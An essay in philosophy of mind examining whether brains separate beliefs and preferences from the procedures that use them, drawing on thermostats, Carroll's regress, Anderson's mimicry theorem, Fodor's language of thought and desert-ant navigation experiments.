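# Whether brains separate beliefs and preferences from the algorithms that use them

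## What is claimed and what the terms mean

People explain one another's behaviour with two sorts of mental state: beliefs, and motivational states such as desires. Sydney walked to the fridge, for example, because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which uses this example, counts these states as the basic materials of folk psychology, the everyday understanding of why people act as they do. Sydney also has to reason from the belief and the desire to the action. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a brain contains anything that matches this scheme, with a store of what the animal takes to be true, a store of what it wants, and separate machinery that works on both.

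The essayist Phil Goetz argued in 2010 that brains do not separate beliefs and preferences from the algorithms that use them. He thinks philosophers since Plato have borrowed the opposing picture of the mind from geometry. In geometry, all the content lies in timeless propositions. The operations that lead from axioms to theorems add nothing to it, and a method that fails to find a proof when one exists is simply a poor method. In the same picture of ethics, a mind holds static propositions, some of which are its values, and applies neutral operators to them. The operators can be correct or incorrect, but they are not part of what the person values.

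Goetz claims that no existing brain has a principled line between propositions and algorithms. He draws two corollaries. First, if whoever describes the brain has to choose where the propositions stop, some of an agent's preferences may lie in the algorithms instead. Second, he thinks no one can reliably tell beliefs from preferences. His examples include a moth that steers by the moon and a child that snatches its hand from something hot. He does not deny that people have values.

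The claim is that no existing brain cleanly separates beliefs and preferences from the algorithms that use them. A single counterexample would refute it, but that counterexample would have to be an existing brain rather than a machine.

### The vocabulary

A proposition is a content that can be true or false, such as "hot things burn". Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Gottlob Frege thought propositions were abstract objects outside space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* notes that such objects cannot cause anything, on the usual assumption that only concrete things have effects. So "propositions in a brain" has to mean stored representations of propositions, which are physical states that carry the content and can affect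 what the animal does.

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. Believing, hoping and doubting that it will rain are three different attitudes to the same proposition. A belief is meant to fit the world and is faulty when it doesn't. A preference ranks one state of affairs above another and moves the agent to bring about the preferred one. Philosophers call this contrast "direction of fit". If a door is open, someone who believes it is shut has made a mistake, but someone who wants it shut has not, and may get up and close it.

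That definition of preference combines a comparison with the power to move the agent, which the literature often treats separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes only the comparison, defining a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". The power to move the agent comes from work on desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. Goetz, who uses "preference" and "value" as synonyms, needs both parts of the definition.

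An algorithm, or procedure, is a step-by-step way of turning inputs and stored contents into outputs. For example, if cell A1 of a spreadsheet holds the number 4 and a rule makes column B twice column A, B1 shows 8. The 4 is a stored content and the doubling is an algorithm. Changing A1 to 5 changes B1 to 10 but leaves the doubling rule as it was. A related distinction is between declarative and procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge is held as facts that many processes can consult, such as the name of a capital city. Procedural knowledge is held in the way a task is done, such as how to stay upright on a bicycle.

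The remaining terms come from decision theory and machine learning. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for every situation or history. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning numbers to states or actions. A planner is the decision procedure, including any errors it makes, that turns a reward function into a policy. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then π = p(R). Someone who watches the agent can observe at most the policy π.

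### Three boundaries

Goetz's claim runs together three boundaries that could stand or fall separately.

Propositions are what a system stores, and algorithms are what it does with them. Beliefs are attitudes that should fit the world, while preferences are attitudes that the world should be made to fit. Goetz's question "bias or preference?" is about the boundary between preferences and decision procedures. If a man's choices consistently deviate in one direction from the preferences he reports, he may be reasoning badly about how to get what he wants, or his way of reasoning may be part of what he wants.

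One of these distinctions can be sharp while another is not. Suppose a mind stores everything as sentences, some of the form "there is reason to do such-and-such", and has no other source of motivation. Its propositions are distinct from its algorithms, but its preferences are just some of its beliefs. Some people have argued that human minds are like this. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that desires are beliefs about what counts in favour of acting, and holds that this is consistent even with the difference in direction of fit. David Lewis attacked a related thesis, that a rational person is moved to make something true to the extent that she believes it good. He showed that it leads to inconsistencies within a standard form of decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires in different ways. Other philosophers have responded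 by reformulating the thesis, and some doubt that the formalism captures the right things. So even people who accept stored propositions disagree about the boundary between belief and preference.

Beliefs also enter preferences in a more ordinary way. Economists commonly describe preferences as rankings of bundles of goods. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences points out, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she plans to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Her ranking of the goods already includes her plans and her beliefs about what wood and bricks are good for. Ranking whole states of affairs avoids this, which is one reason most philosophers take the objects of preference to be propositions.

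### What would make a boundary principled

Any system can be divided in many ways, so Goetz's claim has content only if most of those divisions don't count as "principled", a word he doesn't define. The reading that makes his claim worth disputing is that a boundary is principled when it follows from the system's own organisation rather than only from the describer's convenience.

The best evidence of such a boundary is a separable component, meaning a part that several processes use and that an investigator can identify and change without changing the rest of the system. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon thought that folk psychology already commits people to something close to this. They called the commitment "propositional modularity", and *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* quotes their formulation: propositional attitudes are "functionally discrete, semantically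 interpretable, states that play a causal role".

The result of the test of independent change can depend on what counts as one item. If a mind stores the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" and someone changes it to 20 km, no other stored sentence has to change, and the mind must infer the consequences. If the mind stores a map, moving the peak north also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk from the oasis, all at once. Philosophers who think that some beliefs are map-like would therefore expect single beliefs to fail the test. The map as a whole could still pass, since one can redraw a map without retraining its reader. So if single beliefs failed the test, that alone would not establish Goetz's claim.

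### A thermostat and a kettle

A digital thermostat passes because it stores its target temperature in memory as the number 20, and both the display and the heater control read that number. An electric kettle fails because the shape and alloy of a metal strip in its switch determine the temperature at which the strip bends far enough to cut the power.

The thermostat's setting of 20 passes all three tests. An engineer can find it by watching which memory location changes when somebody presses the "up" button. She can overwrite it with 22 without changing the sensor, the display or the comparison rule. More than one part of the thermostat uses the number, so after that one change the display shows 22 and the heater keeps the room two degrees warmer.

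The thermostat also shows direction of fit in a simple form. If the room is at 15 degrees, a sensor reading of 17 is wrong, but a target of 20 stored in memory is not, and the heater comes on.

In the kettle, an engineer can point to the strip, but that one piece of metal is the thermometer, the target and the switch. No part of it holds only the cut-off temperature. She can fit a strip of a different alloy, but that also changes how far the metal bends for each degree, so she has changed the thermometer too. Nothing else in the kettle uses the cut-off temperature. If the maker prints it on the base, the print is a second copy, and fitting the new strip makes it false. Whether the strip "believes" that the water has boiled or "wants" the boiling to stop has no clear answer, because the same bend measures the heat and breaks the circuit.

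A system can also pass one test and fail another. If the kettle had a screw that adjusted its cut-off point, an engineer could identify that part and turn it separately, but still only one process would use it. Separability comes in degrees, and a brain might well fall somewhere between the kettle and the thermostat.

Suppose the thermostat stores the number 20 and switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Theories of desire disagree about whether that margin is part of what it "wants". The word is in quotation marks because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature allowed that thermostats have beliefs only on strongly dispositional theories, or in a borrowed sense. If to desire something is just to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, the thermostat "wants" a room that swings between 19 and 21 degrees, since that is what its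 actions produce. Critics object that this theory turns mere tics into desires, so that a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. The usual repair is to say that an agent with a desire does whatever it believes likely to bring the thing about. A thermostat has no beliefs about what its actions will bring about, so on the repaired theory it wants nothing.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau instead tie desire to function, meaning what a state is there to do. If the designer chose the margin to spare the heater constant switching, the device serves an end, a long-lived heater, that appears nowhere in its memory. Goetz's first corollary then holds on a small scale, because something like a preference lies in the algorithm. But the designer may instead have wanted a steady 20 degrees and written a careless rule. The circuits could be identical in the two cases, which differ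 in the designer's purpose. Goetz and a defender of function could reasonably disagree about whether a fact about origins belongs to "the system's own organisation".

Reward functions and planners make the ambiguity exact. On one reading the reward is minus the distance from 20 degrees, and the planner is sloppy, because it lets the room drift a full degree before acting. On another reading the reward function also subtracts a cost c each time the heater starts, and the planner makes no errors. Say the room steadily gains a degree in half an hour with the heater on and loses a degree in an hour with it off. A margin of h degrees on either side of 20 then gives an average distance of h/2 and one start every 3h hours, so the cost per hour is

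h/2 + c/(3h),

which is lowest at h = √(2c/3). With c = 1.5, the best margin is exactly one degree. The policy is the same on both readings, and the margin is a mistake on one and a means to something wanted on the other. Opening the case does not help much, since the 20 is in memory either way. A clean line between proposition and algorithm has left the line between preference and decision procedure undrawn.

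### Who holds what

Goetz's natural opponents are the representationalists, who take beliefs to be representations in the head that help cause behaviour. Jerry Fodor held that they are sentences in an inner "language of thought", and philosophers in this tradition half-jokingly speak of a "belief box". Other representationalists require less. For Fred Dretske, having beliefs means having an integrated set of internal states whose function is to track features of the world, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. A brain could meet that condition without anything as tidy as the thermostat's memory.

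Dispositionalists such as Gilbert Ryle and interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson think belief is a pattern in what the whole agent does or would do. They can agree with Goetz that the brain does not separate beliefs and preferences from the algorithms that use them, but deny that belief ever depended on such a separation. Dennett and Davidson also accept that two incompatible sets of beliefs may sometimes fit a person equally well, with no fact to decide between them. Eliminativists go further. Paul Churchland expected a mature neuroscience to drop belief and desire altogether, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that the success of certain neural-network models would cast doubt on the existence of both.

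In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition it makes no sense to ask where in the brain preferences lie. Most economists did not follow him, and the view that preferences are mental states now appears to dominate in economics. Goetz also accepts that preferences exist, but he holds that each one is distributed across an agent's stored knowledge, algorithms and surroundings, and that a change in any of these makes it a different preference.

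## The view that facts and procedures are interchangeable

The most general argument for Goetz's claim comes from programming. A programmer can store knowledge as a fact that her program looks up, or she can build it into the program's steps. Someone who sees only what the program does often can't tell which she chose. If brains allow the same freedom, the line between propositions and algorithms may be a choice made by whoever describes the brain. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, found a limit to this freedom in 1895.

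### Carroll's regress

Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* uses an argument from the first proof in Euclid. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and asks Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept it.

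Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a further premise, C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and still declines Z, saying he might fail to see that it follows from A, B and C. So Achilles writes down D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then he needs E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps and the Tortoise expects several million more.

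Achilles goes wrong by treating the step from premises to conclusion as one more premise. Logicians call the step of concluding Q from P and "if P then Q" modus ponens. A premise that describes this step is unnecessary for someone who takes it, and no number of such premises will get someone who won't take it to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer means learning to do something. The dialogue drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime, according to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

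The same holds for a computer. With A, B and C in memory and no program running, it will never produce Z. The argument, whose example comes from geometry, supports Goetz against the geometrical picture, because a complete set of propositions produces no conclusions by itself. But it also means that any system that reasons must have at least one procedure that it simply runs, and so cannot consist of stored propositions alone.

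Very little has to stay procedural. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single "universal" machine can mimic any other. If someone codes the other machine's table as symbols and supplies them as input, the universal machine behaves as the other machine would. Rules that were procedure in the original machine are data in the universal one. The universal machine still needs a table of its own, because Carroll's regress shows that not every rule can be data, but that table can stay the same whichever machine it mimics.

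### The dispute in artificial intelligence

In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers argued about whether a program's knowledge should be stored as facts or as procedures. Goldstein and Papert favored procedures in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*. They thought intelligence depends more on using large amounts of varied knowledge in procedural ways than on having a few general principles. Terry Winograd had already built a program that answered questions and carried out commands given in ordinary English. The title of his account of it, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, shows that he also favored procedures.

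Winograd set out the arguments in a 1975 paper on what he called the declarative/procedural controversy. The blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012) quotes the paper's main claims. Winograd wrote that the natural way to give a robot the knowledge to stack toy blocks on a table is to write a program that builds stacks. He thought the same of playing games and even of proving theorems in geometry. He also found it extremely difficult to state second-order knowledge, meaning knowledge about other knowledge, as facts independent of a particular reasoning process. Procedures also make it easy to include rules of thumb about what to try first.

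Defenders of declarative knowledge could point to its flexibility. The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner, whom the same post quotes, compare two ways of giving a computer the knowledge that all men are mortal. It can store the general statement and apply general rules of inference to it, or it can have a special procedure that records an individual as mortal whenever somebody enters that individual as human. If a user enters Socrates as human, both programs record him as mortal. If the user enters Zeus as not mortal, the first program can conclude that Zeus isn't human, but the special procedure does nothing because nobody has entered a new human.

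The philosopher Jason Stanley argued that the distinction between facts and procedures concerns only different ways of programming a computer to reach the same states of knowledge. The blog post objects that a procedure can also end in an action, such as stacking blocks, which is neither true nor false. Turing's result shows that someone can always write the procedure down as a list of instructions ("in this state, do that"), but the list need not contain any general truth about blocks. The claim that facts can be turned into procedures is therefore easier to defend than the claim that every procedure can be turned back into facts about the world.

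Much of the dispute was about convenience. In *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, Wilks (1974) compared language programs partly by how easy their procedural and static representations were to understand. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) wanted larger units of knowledge, which he called frames, with facts and procedures more closely connected inside them. If a designer can draw the boundary between facts and procedures wherever it makes a program easiest to read and modify, the boundary looks like a matter of taste. But an animal that learns also has to modify what it knows, so ease of modification may matter to the animal too.

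### Anderson's mimicry argument

The psychologist John Anderson gave the argument a mathematical form during a dispute among his colleagues over how the brain represents mental images. One camp thought it uses something like a picture. The other, which included Anderson, thought it uses abstract propositions. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) tried to show that no behavioural experiment could decide between them, because any test of a representation requires assumptions about the processes that work on it.

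He described a mind as a model M with a set of possible internal states and three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal state. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal state into a response. A mimic of M uses a one-to-one map f, which assigns each state of M its own state in another format, and which has a computable inverse, f⁻¹. The two models then run as follows.

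1. M encodes the stimulus S as the state I = E(S). The mimic encodes S as f(I).
2. M transforms I into J = T(I). The mimic uses T* = f T f⁻¹, which we read from right to left: translate back into M's format, apply T, translate forward again. So T*(f(I)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I)))) = f(T(I)) = f(J).
3. M responds with R = D(J). The mimic uses D* = D f⁻¹, so D*(f(J)) = D(f⁻¹(f(J))) = D(J) = R.

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so the mimic responds to every stimulus as the original does. It also takes the same number of steps.

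The digital thermostat described earlier has a target t of 20 degrees and a sensor reading r of 17, and it heats the room whenever r is below t. A second thermostat could instead store the sum u = t + r and the difference v = t − r, which are 37 and 3. These determine the original numbers, because t = (u + v)/2 and r = (u − v)/2. The second thermostat heats the room whenever v is above zero. Its display shows (u + v)/2, which is 20, and its "up" button adds one to both stored numbers. Nobody could tell the two thermostats apart from the outside, but no part of the second one's memory holds the target alone. An engineer who looks for the memory location that changes with the button will find two, and both also change when the room warms up.

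Anderson worked through an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. An imagery model stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. The model that mimics it stores a list of statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles. If it followed the recipe f T f⁻¹ literally, the mimic would turn its list into a grid, rotate the grid, and turn it back into a list. But rotation changes only an angle in the list, so the mimic can alter that angle a little at each step instead. Both models then need more steps for a letter that starts further from upright.

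Anderson proved something narrower than the claim that facts and procedures are interchangeable. He compared pictures with propositions, and he explicitly excluded procedures from what he counted as propositions. His map also has to preserve every difference between M's internal states. If M has one state for "the target is 20" and another for "the target is 22", the mimic needs two states too. So the map can change how a system stores information, and even spread one item over several places, but it can't move the information from the changing state into the fixed rules.

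### Turning a fact into part of a program

A technique called partial evaluation does exactly that. Suppose a program p takes two inputs, s and d, and we know that s will never change. We can carry out in advance all the work that depends only on s. What remains is a specialised program pₛ that needs only d and gives the same result:

pₛ(d) = p(s, d) for every d.

A program can raise x to the power n by multiplying copies of x together, counting them until it has used n. If n will always be 3, we can replace the program with x × x × x. The new program has no counter and no stored 3, so a programmer who wants fourth powers has to rewrite the multiplication instead of changing a 3 to a 4.

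An interpreter is a general program that reads a list of facts and rules and applies them to its input. If the list is fixed, the interpreter can be specialised to it, producing a program that behaves as if it had the list but doesn't contain it. Practice seems to do something similar in people when it turns instructions they once recited into habits.

The technique works only while s stays fixed. If the list may change while the program is running, it belongs with d, and the program has to keep some record of it. Whether a fact can be built into a procedure therefore depends on whether the system might ever need to revise it.

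### Yew and hemlock

A hypothetical "fact-storing animal" stores the facts "yew is toxic" and "hemlock is toxic", along with the instruction "do not eat what is toxic". When it tastes a plant, a general reasoning procedure looks up whether the plant is toxic and applies the instruction, so the animal spits the plant out if it is toxic.

Partial evaluation can replace both the list of toxic plants and the procedure that reasons from it. It works out in advance what the procedure would do for each plant on the list, which leaves two reflexes: spit on tasting yew, and spit on tasting hemlock. A second animal, the reflex animal, has these two reflexes and swallows everything else. It contains neither the word "toxic" nor the instruction, but it does the same thing as the first animal with every plant that either one tastes.

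Goetz's question about the child who pulls its hand away from something hot also applies to the reflex animal. Does it believe that yew is toxic and want to avoid poison, does it simply dislike yew, or does it have only a motor program? Its feeding behaviour gives no reason to choose one of these explanations over the others. Someone who tried to list its values by extracting its propositions would find nothing to list, although it avoids poison as reliably as its neighbour.

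The animals behave differently when something new happens. Suppose both learn of an antidote that makes yew harmless for a day and take it, and each wants to get rid of a rat.

| Situation | Fact-storing animal | Reflex animal |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes yew or hemlock | Spits it out | Spits it out |
| Tastes bread | Swallows it | Swallows it |
| Has taken the antidote, tastes yew | Swallows it | Spits it out |
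| Wants to poison a rat | Puts yew in the bait | Has no use for yew |

The fact-storing animal only has to change one fact, from "yew is toxic" to "yew is toxic unless one has taken the antidote". Every behavior that uses the fact then changes too, including whether the animal lets its young eat yew after they have taken the antidote. The reflex animal has no stored fact to change. A surgeon could cut its yew reflex, but it would then keep swallowing yew after the antidote had worn off.

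In the case of the rat, the fact-storing animal uses the same belief that led it to avoid yew, but now with the aim of getting the rat to eat it, and it also has to assume that yew poisons rats. It can do this because its belief about yew is separate from its wish not to be poisoned. The yew reflex combines that belief and that wish, and it does nothing until yew is in the animal's mouth.

A defender of interchangeability can patch the reflex animal by adding a reflex for tasting yew after the antidote, another for baiting rats, and so on for every test an experimenter lists. No finite list of tests can rule out an animal patched in this way. But the animal needs many more reflexes as the plants and uses increase. With 40 toxic plants and 5 uses for knowing about them, the fact-storing animal needs about 45 items (40 facts and 5 rules), while the reflex animal needs 200 reflexes, one for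 each plant in each use. If the animals discover another toxic plant, the fact-storing animal needs one new fact and the reflex animal needs five new reflexes.

The problem is worse when the facts can change, because a complete table of reflexes may need 2ᵏ rows if what the animal should do depends on k yes-or-no facts. With 30 such facts, that is more than a billion rows. The patched animal's internal state must also change when it hears about the antidote, or it could not respond differently afterwards. So it has some memory of the news, even if no part of it stores that news separately. When an animal learns one fact and correctly changes many different behaviours at once, a giant table of reflexes is still logically possible but very implausible.

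Goetz uses this kind of divergence in his own argument. He proposes that rival human value systems divide values differently among propositions, algorithms and the environment. He thinks these divisions gave the same results in most situations our ancestors met, and that people disagree about ethics when they try to extend them to the new, man-made environment. The two animals fit his proposal well, but they also raise a problem for him. If the way an animal divides the work affects what it does when the world changes, then the division is a fact about the animal, and an observer can't draw the line just anywhere. Goetz could reply that real brains mix the two arrangements so thoroughly that there is no clean line to draw. That may be true, but it is a claim about how brains are built, and being able to translate facts into procedures doesn't establish it.

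### Time and the cost of access

Anderson's critics thought his standard for a psychological model was too weak. Zenon Pylyshyn, who also believed that images are propositional, objected in 1979 that two models can have the same inputs and outputs but work quite differently, and that processing time and complexity help to tell them apart. If a mind stores N facts and can go straight to the one it needs to change, the change takes the same time however large N is. A mimic that follows the recipe f T f⁻¹ literally has to translate all N facts, change one, and translate them all back, so it slows down as N grows.

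Anderson anticipated this problem. He assumed that the mimic's operations could be fast enough to match the original's timing, and he admitted that knowledge of the brain's physiology might rule this out. He also pointed out that following the recipe literally rarely gives the simplest mimic. For the tilted letter, changing one angle is enough. I think his answer is right but limited. Reaction times can rule out an inefficient mimic, but not one whose number of steps grows at the same rate as the original's.

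Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that the theorem supports Anderson's conclusion. He listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. No such function links a sketch of a face to the sentence "he has a long nose", because many different faces fit the sentence. Anderson's proof requires a propositional description complete enough to recover the picture, and Anderson took it as generally conceded that such a description exists. Hayes-Roth also held that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance.

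Anderson himself accepted that efficiency might narrow the choice. He gave the example of INTERLISP, a programming language with lists for symbolic structures, arrays for grids and strings for sequences. Its predecessor had only lists. A programmer can store a picture as a list, but processing it that way is far slower, and the designers had to add the other formats for practical reasons. By the same reasoning, he found it compelling that people have three codes, for spatial, verbal and abstract information, even though a theory with one code would be simpler.

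In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), David Kirsh argued that how explicit information is depends on how quickly a system can get at it and use it. He thought the image of a word printed on a page misleads us by making explicitness look like a matter of what is visible. "5" and "the cube root of 125" pick out the same number, but most people have to do some work before they can use the second. On this view explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the system doing the reading, so a coded message can be explicit to a machine that deciphers it at once even though it is obscure to everyone else.

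Kirsh's definition handles the sum-and-difference thermostat better than a search for one memory location does. The thermostat's circuits can recover the target with one addition and one halving, and an engineer who knows the code can change only the target by altering both numbers. The target is spread across two numbers but is still easy to use and revise. The reflex animal has no easy way to get from its reflexes to "yew is toxic". It might find out by feeding itself yew and noticing that it spits, but it has no process that does this, and it would spit in the same way if yew merely tasted bad. So the difference between holding a fact and having it built into a procedure can be real even if it isn't a difference in where the information is stored.

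The mimicry argument and partial evaluation together prove that a record of inputs and outputs doesn't settle where a system stores its knowledge. Inferring what people want from what they choose involves a similar ambiguity, because different combinations of aims and ways of deciding can produce the same choices. Neither argument shows that every internal organisation describes a particular brain equally well. Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological evidence, and thought the matter would be settled if someone could open the brain and see whether it operated on pictures or propositions.

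Anderson was much less hopeful about indirect evidence. Damage to the right half of the brain tends to impair spatial tasks and damage to the left half verbal ones, which some psychologists took to mean that the two halves store different kinds of information. Anderson replied that both halves might work on the same propositions with different procedures. He cited an experiment by Patterson and Bradshaw in which people compared a test face with one they had memorised. They did better with the right half of the brain when the faces were easy to tell apart and with the left half when they were hard to tell apart, although they had memorised the faces in the same way in both cases. Someone who loses an ability after brain damage may therefore have lost a procedure but kept the facts it used.

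## The view that brains store sentence-like symbols and run rules on them

Jerry Fodor thought that the human mind works much more like the fact-storing animal than like the reflex animal. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he proposed that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, which has its own words and grammar and is in place before they learn any spoken language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the mind stores Mentalese sentences in memory locations and manipulates them by mechanical rules. If Fodor is right, Goetz is wrong about at least one kind of brain, because the sentences are separate from the rules that manipulate them.

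### Belief and desire boxes

On Fodor's view, whether a stored sentence is a belief or a desire depends on how the rest of the mind uses it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge and someone who only wants there to be beer in the fridge have the same Mentalese sentence in their heads. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer pictured this difference in use as two boxes. The mind uses sentences in the belief box as premises about how things are, and sentences in the desire box as goals. The boxes stand for roles rather than places, so the sentences in one box could be scattered all over the brain.

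Stich, in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, collected everyday facts that make this picture attractive. One is that beliefs and desires seem to interact according to their form. Suppose Sven wants to visit New Zealand:

1. His desire box contains VISIT NEW ZEALAND.
2. His belief box contains TO VISIT NEW ZEALAND IT IS NECESSARY TO OBTAIN A VISA.
3. A rule looks for a desire of the form "do A" and a belief of the form "to do A it is necessary to do B", and writes "do B" in the desire box. Sven now wants to obtain a visa.

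The rule depends only on the form of the two sentences, so it also works if he wants to open a door and believes he needs a key.

Stich also asked what it would take for sentences in someone's head to be beliefs. He imagined a tiny screen inside the skull that displays a sentence for everything its owner believes. If a surgeon could remove the screen without changing anything the person thinks or does, the sentences would be a by-product. But suppose an inference device scans the screen, reads "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". If covering the second sentence stops the device from adding the third, the sentences function as beliefs. This is close to the test for a separable component, in which an experimenter blocks one item alone and observes how another process changes. Defenders of Mentalese can't cover up a sentence in a living brain, so they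 have mostly argued from what people can think.

### Systematicity and recombination

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Philosophers call this the systematicity of thought. Mentalese explains it easily, because whoever can form JOHN LOVES MARY has the three words and a way of combining them, and needs nothing more to form MARY LOVES JOHN. If each thought were instead a single state without parts, like one light on a panel, a mind could easily have the light for one thought without the light for the other, and we would expect to meet people who understood only one of the two.

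The parts of sentence-like symbols also recombine freely. With 20 names and 10 verbs, a mind can form 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 thoughts like "John loves Mary" out of 30 symbols. If it can put one sentence inside another, as in "Ann doubts that John loves Mary", only memory and time limit the number. Attitudes combine with contents in the same way. Someone who has just met a neighbour called Priya can believe, fear or hope that John loves Priya, without learning each attitude separately.

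These arguments don't establish that the symbols are sentences. A map with a church north of a pub can be redrawn with the pub north of the church, so maps are systematic too. In *The best game in town*, a defence of the language of thought, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) accept this point and credit it to Elisabeth Camp. But the arguments give some support to a boundary between contents and what the mind does with them, because a content that turns up in many combinations has to stay the same in each. The arguments also apply to wanting. Anyone who can want John to forgive Mary can want Mary to forgive John, so at least some desires seem to have contents with parts.

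### Rules that are not sentences

Fodor held that the thoughts a mind passes through must be explicit symbols, but that the rules leading from one thought to the next may be part of how the machine works rather than stored sentences. He made this point in *Psychosemantics* (1987), in reply to Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early although its code contains no rule to do so. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take the same view of logical inference. They describe its rules as "built into the architecture" and hold that a person's beliefs cannot alter them. Carroll's regress, in which Achilles keeps writing down rules as premises, shows that Fodor had to allow for at least some rules that are not stored as sentences.

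With this concession, Fodor's distinction separates data from rules, but the data don't include everything the agent knows. Sven behaves as if he knows that wanting an end is a reason to want the means, but neither of his boxes contains a sentence to that effect.

Some of what Sven values could be missing from the boxes in the same way. Suppose his rule has an extra clause that stops it from writing "do B" in the desire box when B involves deceiving an official. He will never come to want a forged visa, however badly he wants to travel. An investigator who read every sentence in both boxes would find nothing about honesty. Goetz's first corollary, that some preferences may lie in the algorithms, could therefore be true of a mind that stores its beliefs exactly as Fodor said.

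Fodor could answer that the extra clause is a limit on Sven's reasoning rather than one of his preferences, because Sven can't weigh it against anything else he wants. That is a reasonable use of the word "preference", but it would exclude much of what people ordinarily call their values. For example, many people who refuse to lie to officials don't weigh that refusal against other things they want.

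### The desert ant's home vector

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and his co-author Adam King gave a different argument for stored memory in 2009. They thought a brain needs a memory that one process can write to, that keeps its contents for as long as necessary, and that other processes can read. They also thought this memory should be addressable, meaning that a process can go straight to the item it needs. A Turing machine is very inefficient because it can't do this and has to move along its tape past everything in between. Gallistel and King doubted that changes in the strength of connections between neurons, the usual candidate for the brain's memory, could meet these requirements.

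One of their main examples is the desert ant *Cataglyphis*. It wanders over flat ground in the Sahara, often with no landmarks, and may cover more than 100 metres before it finds food. Then it walks straight home. To do this it keeps track of its position relative to the nest, which biologists call path integration. Let x and y be the ant's distance east and north of the nest. Whenever it walks a length l at an angle θ from east, the totals change as follows:

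x becomes x + l cos θ, and y becomes y + l sin θ.

An ant that walks 30 metres east from its nest and then 40 metres north ends at x = 30, y = 40, measured from the nest. The nest is then √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, roughly southwest. This distance and direction are called the home vector. The ant doesn't have to use these coordinates, but any method that gives the same answer has to keep a running total from one step to the next. The ant can't get that total from anything it sees or smells at the end of its search.

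In 2006, biologists from Ulm and Zürich published an experiment on how the ant measures distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder, then caught them at the feeder and changed the length of their legs. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. Each ant then got a piece of food and walked home in a parallel channel that continued well past the expected position of the nest. When an ant has walked as far as it set out to, it paces back and forth in search of the entrance, so the centre of this search shows the distance it intended to walk. The biologists then returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again on a later visit to the feeder, after they had also walked there on their new legs.

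| Median distance walked before searching (25 ants in each group) | Normal legs | Stilts | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs altered at the feeder, after the outward walk | 10.20 m | 15.30 m | 5.75 m |
| Legs already altered on the outward walk | – | 10.55 m | 10.25 m |

The ants can't have been walking for a fixed time. Normal ants averaged 0.31 metres a second, so they took about 33 seconds to get home. Ants on stilts were slightly slower, at 0.29 metres a second, so a 33-second timer would have stopped them after about 9.5 metres.

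Strides explain the results better, though not perfectly. A normal stride was 13.0 millimetres long, a stride on stilts 14.8 and a stride on stumps 8.6. If the ants had repeated the number of strides in a normal walk home, they would have covered about 11.6 metres on stilts and 6.7 on stumps. The ants erred in the directions this predicts, but those on stilts went much further than 11.6 metres. The biologists attributed the difference to speed, because ants take longer strides when they walk faster. They predicted 14.25 metres by assuming that ants on stilts ran home at 0.48 metres a second, well above the average they had measured. This makes the agreement less impressive, although the same group reported a good fit a year later after comparing strides at a common stepping rate. The ant doesn't literally count its strides. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* describes a mechanism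 that combines the number of strides with their length. Presumably the ant judges the length from its leg movements, and misjudges it after a bristle is glued on at the feeder.

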